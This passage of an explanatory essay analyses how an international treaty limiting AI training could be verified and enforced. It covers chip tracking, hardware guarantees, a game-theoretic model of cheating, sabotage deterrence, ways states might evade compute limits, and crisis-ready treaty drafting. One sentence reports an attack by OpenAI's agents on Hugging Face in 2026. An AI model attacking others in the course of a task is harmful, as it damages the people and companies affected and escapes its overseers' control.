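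Another method uses slow cables. Chips training a model constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Slow cables would not be enough on their own, because one group of 128 H100s could reach the draft's limit in about three months.

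A third method builds the check into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a secure processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip, that can report what the chip is doing or prevent it from breaking a rule. Governments would worry that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on these devices, suggests using two processors, one from each side, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ.

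They also propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices for testing. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. With 5,000, it would be over 99 per cent. Random testing is therefore good at exposing tampering on the scale that a large secret training run needs, but it could easily miss a single altered device used to steal a model.

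In 2025 *Technical Requirements* rated how close each measure was to being usable.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, keeping monitors on site, watching for new chip factories | High (no technical obstacle) |
| Moving chips into registered data centres, inspecting chip factories, making chips that can run models but not train them | Medium (considerable work needed) |
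| Chips that report their own location, limits built into chips, software that monitors what chips are doing | Low (not even a working prototype) |

Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the hardware guarantee could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and preferred an estimate of two to five years. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors and cameras, which is feasible but means letting foreigners into some of a country's most sensitive buildings.

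*Technical Requirements* recommends developing these tools and tracking chips now, because both will be harder to do in a hurry. Governments would then have the ability to halt development before deciding whether to use it.

### What a cheat could gain

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement may be more stable if the chips only report how they are used, rather than block violations. If one country catches the other cheating, it can start racing the same day, because nothing in its own chips prevents it. If the chips blocked violations, a country that secretly disabled the restrictions on its own chips would gain a longer lead, since its rival's chips would still be restricted.

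They support this with a model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power, and winning a race is worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a disaster that ruins both sides. If a race has a probability p of ending in disaster, and otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability q, cheating does not pay as long as

W(1 − p)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and p = 10 per cent as reasonable values. The agreement then holds if q is below 74 per cent, so a cheat would need odds of nearly three to one of winning the race. If the other side found out at once, the race would be roughly even, with q close to 50 per cent.

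The result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. If the value of winning, W, is 2, q has to be below 56 per cent. If W is 3, q has to be below 37 per cent, and the agreement fails even when detection is instant, because both powers would prefer an even race. Aarne and Petrie say W could be between 2 and 10 for a government that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. A greater risk of disaster would offset a higher W. If W is 3 and the risk is 40 per cent, the limit on q returns to 56 per cent.

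The model also assumes that a government would see defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. Aarne and Petrie make a small mistake when they write that cheating is never worthwhile if p is above 1/W. By their own formula, the threshold is 1 − 1/W.

q depends on the detection time. Under the draft, a country that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy it, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. These steps take at least six days if the parties use all the time allowed. By the detection-time condition, with the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, discovery after six days would deter a country from cheating even if its yearly gain were 500 times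 its later yearly loss.

But the threat of discovery won't deter a cheat who can win by the sixth day. In six days, 10,000 hidden H100s could do about five times as much training as the draft allows, which would be a serious breach but probably not enough to win. A training run a thousand times the limit would take the same chips more than three years, although 100,000 chips could do it in 117 days. Nobody knows how much training a decisive system would need.

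Aarne and Petrie accept that if a party could cheat and win within hours, reports from the chips would come too late and built-in rules would be safer. They did not find such a fast win plausible in April 2025. It becomes more plausible as AI does more of the research, because each improvement could then lead to the next much faster.

The six days also begin only when somebody becomes suspicious, which took years in the case of CFC-11. An inspection then needs the Council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The other government would have to rely on its own spies and decide what the refusal meant.

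### From sanctions to air strikes

If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also lists visa bans, frozen assets and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any member may also take "protective actions" against a country that is about to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has signed. These include cyberattacks on its AI projects, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres.

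The draft allows protective actions only as a last resort. A country that attacks must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters, and it remains a possible target after it leaves.

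Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but the United States and China both have them, so neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres except in desperation. The more believable threat between them is to resume the AI race, which would also hurt the country that resumed it.

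As *Technical Requirements* summarises it, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would have states threaten sabotage from the start to deter each other from building destabilising AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and combine it with export controls and better security to keep AI away from terrorists and rogue states. This form of deterrence needs no treaty and very little trust, and governments already have the spies and hackers to attempt it.

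Sabotage still depends on knowing what a rival is doing, and without inspections a government has to guess. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that a new data centre will give its rival a decisive lead. The government would lose 100 units if that happened, and 20 units from retaliation if it sabotaged the centre. Waiting has an expected loss of 30, so it attacks. If inspectors could visit the site and reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would be only 5 and the government would leave the data centre alone.

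The sabotage strategy also has no agreed line between ordinary AI development and a project that justifies an attack, so each government would draw its own. The players in RAND's exercise showed how easily officials disagree about what they are seeing. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations may be too high or too low, but both sides would know what it was.

### Getting around the limits

A government determined to cheat could hide chips before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Such a wide range suggests that outsiders know little about where chips are. If a government kept even 10,000 H100s at a secret site, it could break the training limit in little more than a day.

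The draft treaty would monitor people as well as chips to detect secret projects. A secret project needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it in return for asylum. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice who has disappeared. This would work best against a large project. A government that relied on a few dozen trusted people and kept them on a military base would be much harder to catch.

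A party that wanted to cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 15 H100s each would all be below the registration threshold, and each would use about as much power as four electric kettles. Together they could reach the 10^24 limit in eight days with perfect connections between them, or in 78 days at a tenth of full efficiency. The chips would cost about $47 million, which a government could afford.

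The draft bans such networks and any research into improving them, but the ban does not help inspectors find the networks. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. That should work for new chips, but those already sold will remain a problem until they wear out.

Better algorithms may be the most serious difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven alone.

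The research ban would be useful even if it only slowed progress. At a third of the usual pace, the same hundredfold reduction would take nearly thirteen years. The technical body could also lower the limits as algorithms improved, though eventually it would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They admit that a small group working on a new approach with common equipment might escape notice. Interviewing researchers will also reveal less if AI systems do the research.

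### Power over other people's AI

Tracking researchers and monitoring computers would give governments powers they could misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful superintelligence project might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Aarne and Petrie would limit the hardware controls to specialised AI chips and exempt phones and personal computers. They would also require several states to approve any change to the rules. They note that chips which only report their activity give governments no new way to block anyone's work.

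These replies address abuse inside a country better than they address the power that the draft gives the United States and China. If a hospital in France wanted to train a medium-sized model, inspectors from both countries would normally have to approve it. The Council could also amend the treaty on its own, so the two could change the other members' obligations without asking them. A country that objected could leave, but it would lose its chips. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it can act quickly. They expect it to grow, but other governments may want seats on it before they sign.

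The halt would also delay any benefits of more capable models, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies this, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand expensive precautions against far smaller risks. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a halt is justified only if it reduces the danger as well as postponing it. If researchers learned nothing during a twenty-year halt, the world would lose twenty years of benefits and then face the same 10 per cent chance of extinction.

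It is uncertain whether safety researchers would learn enough under the draft treaty. They could still experiment on existing models, which are much more capable than those Amodei thought too weak to study in 2023. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems more advanced than any the treaty would allow. They would lift the restrictions after safety researchers had a years-long record of success, and it is unclear how researchers could achieve this without building the more advanced systems.

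### A treaty text ready for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States and China are unlikely to agree to binding limits under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. China's objection may be easier to overcome than it seems, because Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models. But their training methods are still secret, and inspectors would most need to see those.

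Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, and they want governments to have treaty texts ready before one happens. They cite the 2016 amendment that extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. American officials had a complete draft years before enough governments supported it, so agreement came relatively quickly once that support existed. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling a treaty's scope and main obligations in advance, dividing the rest into parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and using existing institutions to enforce it.

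The HFC amendment is an encouraging example, but it was an easy case because it added new gases to a treaty that already had every country as a member, a fund and thirty years of experience. An AI treaty would have to create most of this from nothing. The MIRI draft meets the first recommendation well and leaves many details to annexes that governments could adapt, but its Council, technical body and inspectors do not exist.

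A crisis may not produce agreement either. Covid-19 harmed every country, yet governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and built little that would help in the next pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for cooperation already exist. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 met few of these conditions. It mainly harmed one company, and no treaty followed.

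Waiting for a crisis also conflicts with the purpose of the MIRI draft, which is to stop companies before they train a dangerous system. A crisis serious enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing might come from a system that somebody has already trained. *Technical Requirements* includes a plan for this situation, called Last-minute Wake-up. Governments would first deal with the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power, possibly including how people run existing models. Officials preparing a treaty text in advance would therefore also need to draft rules for finding and shutting down existing copies, and agree on who may enter whose data centres to do it.
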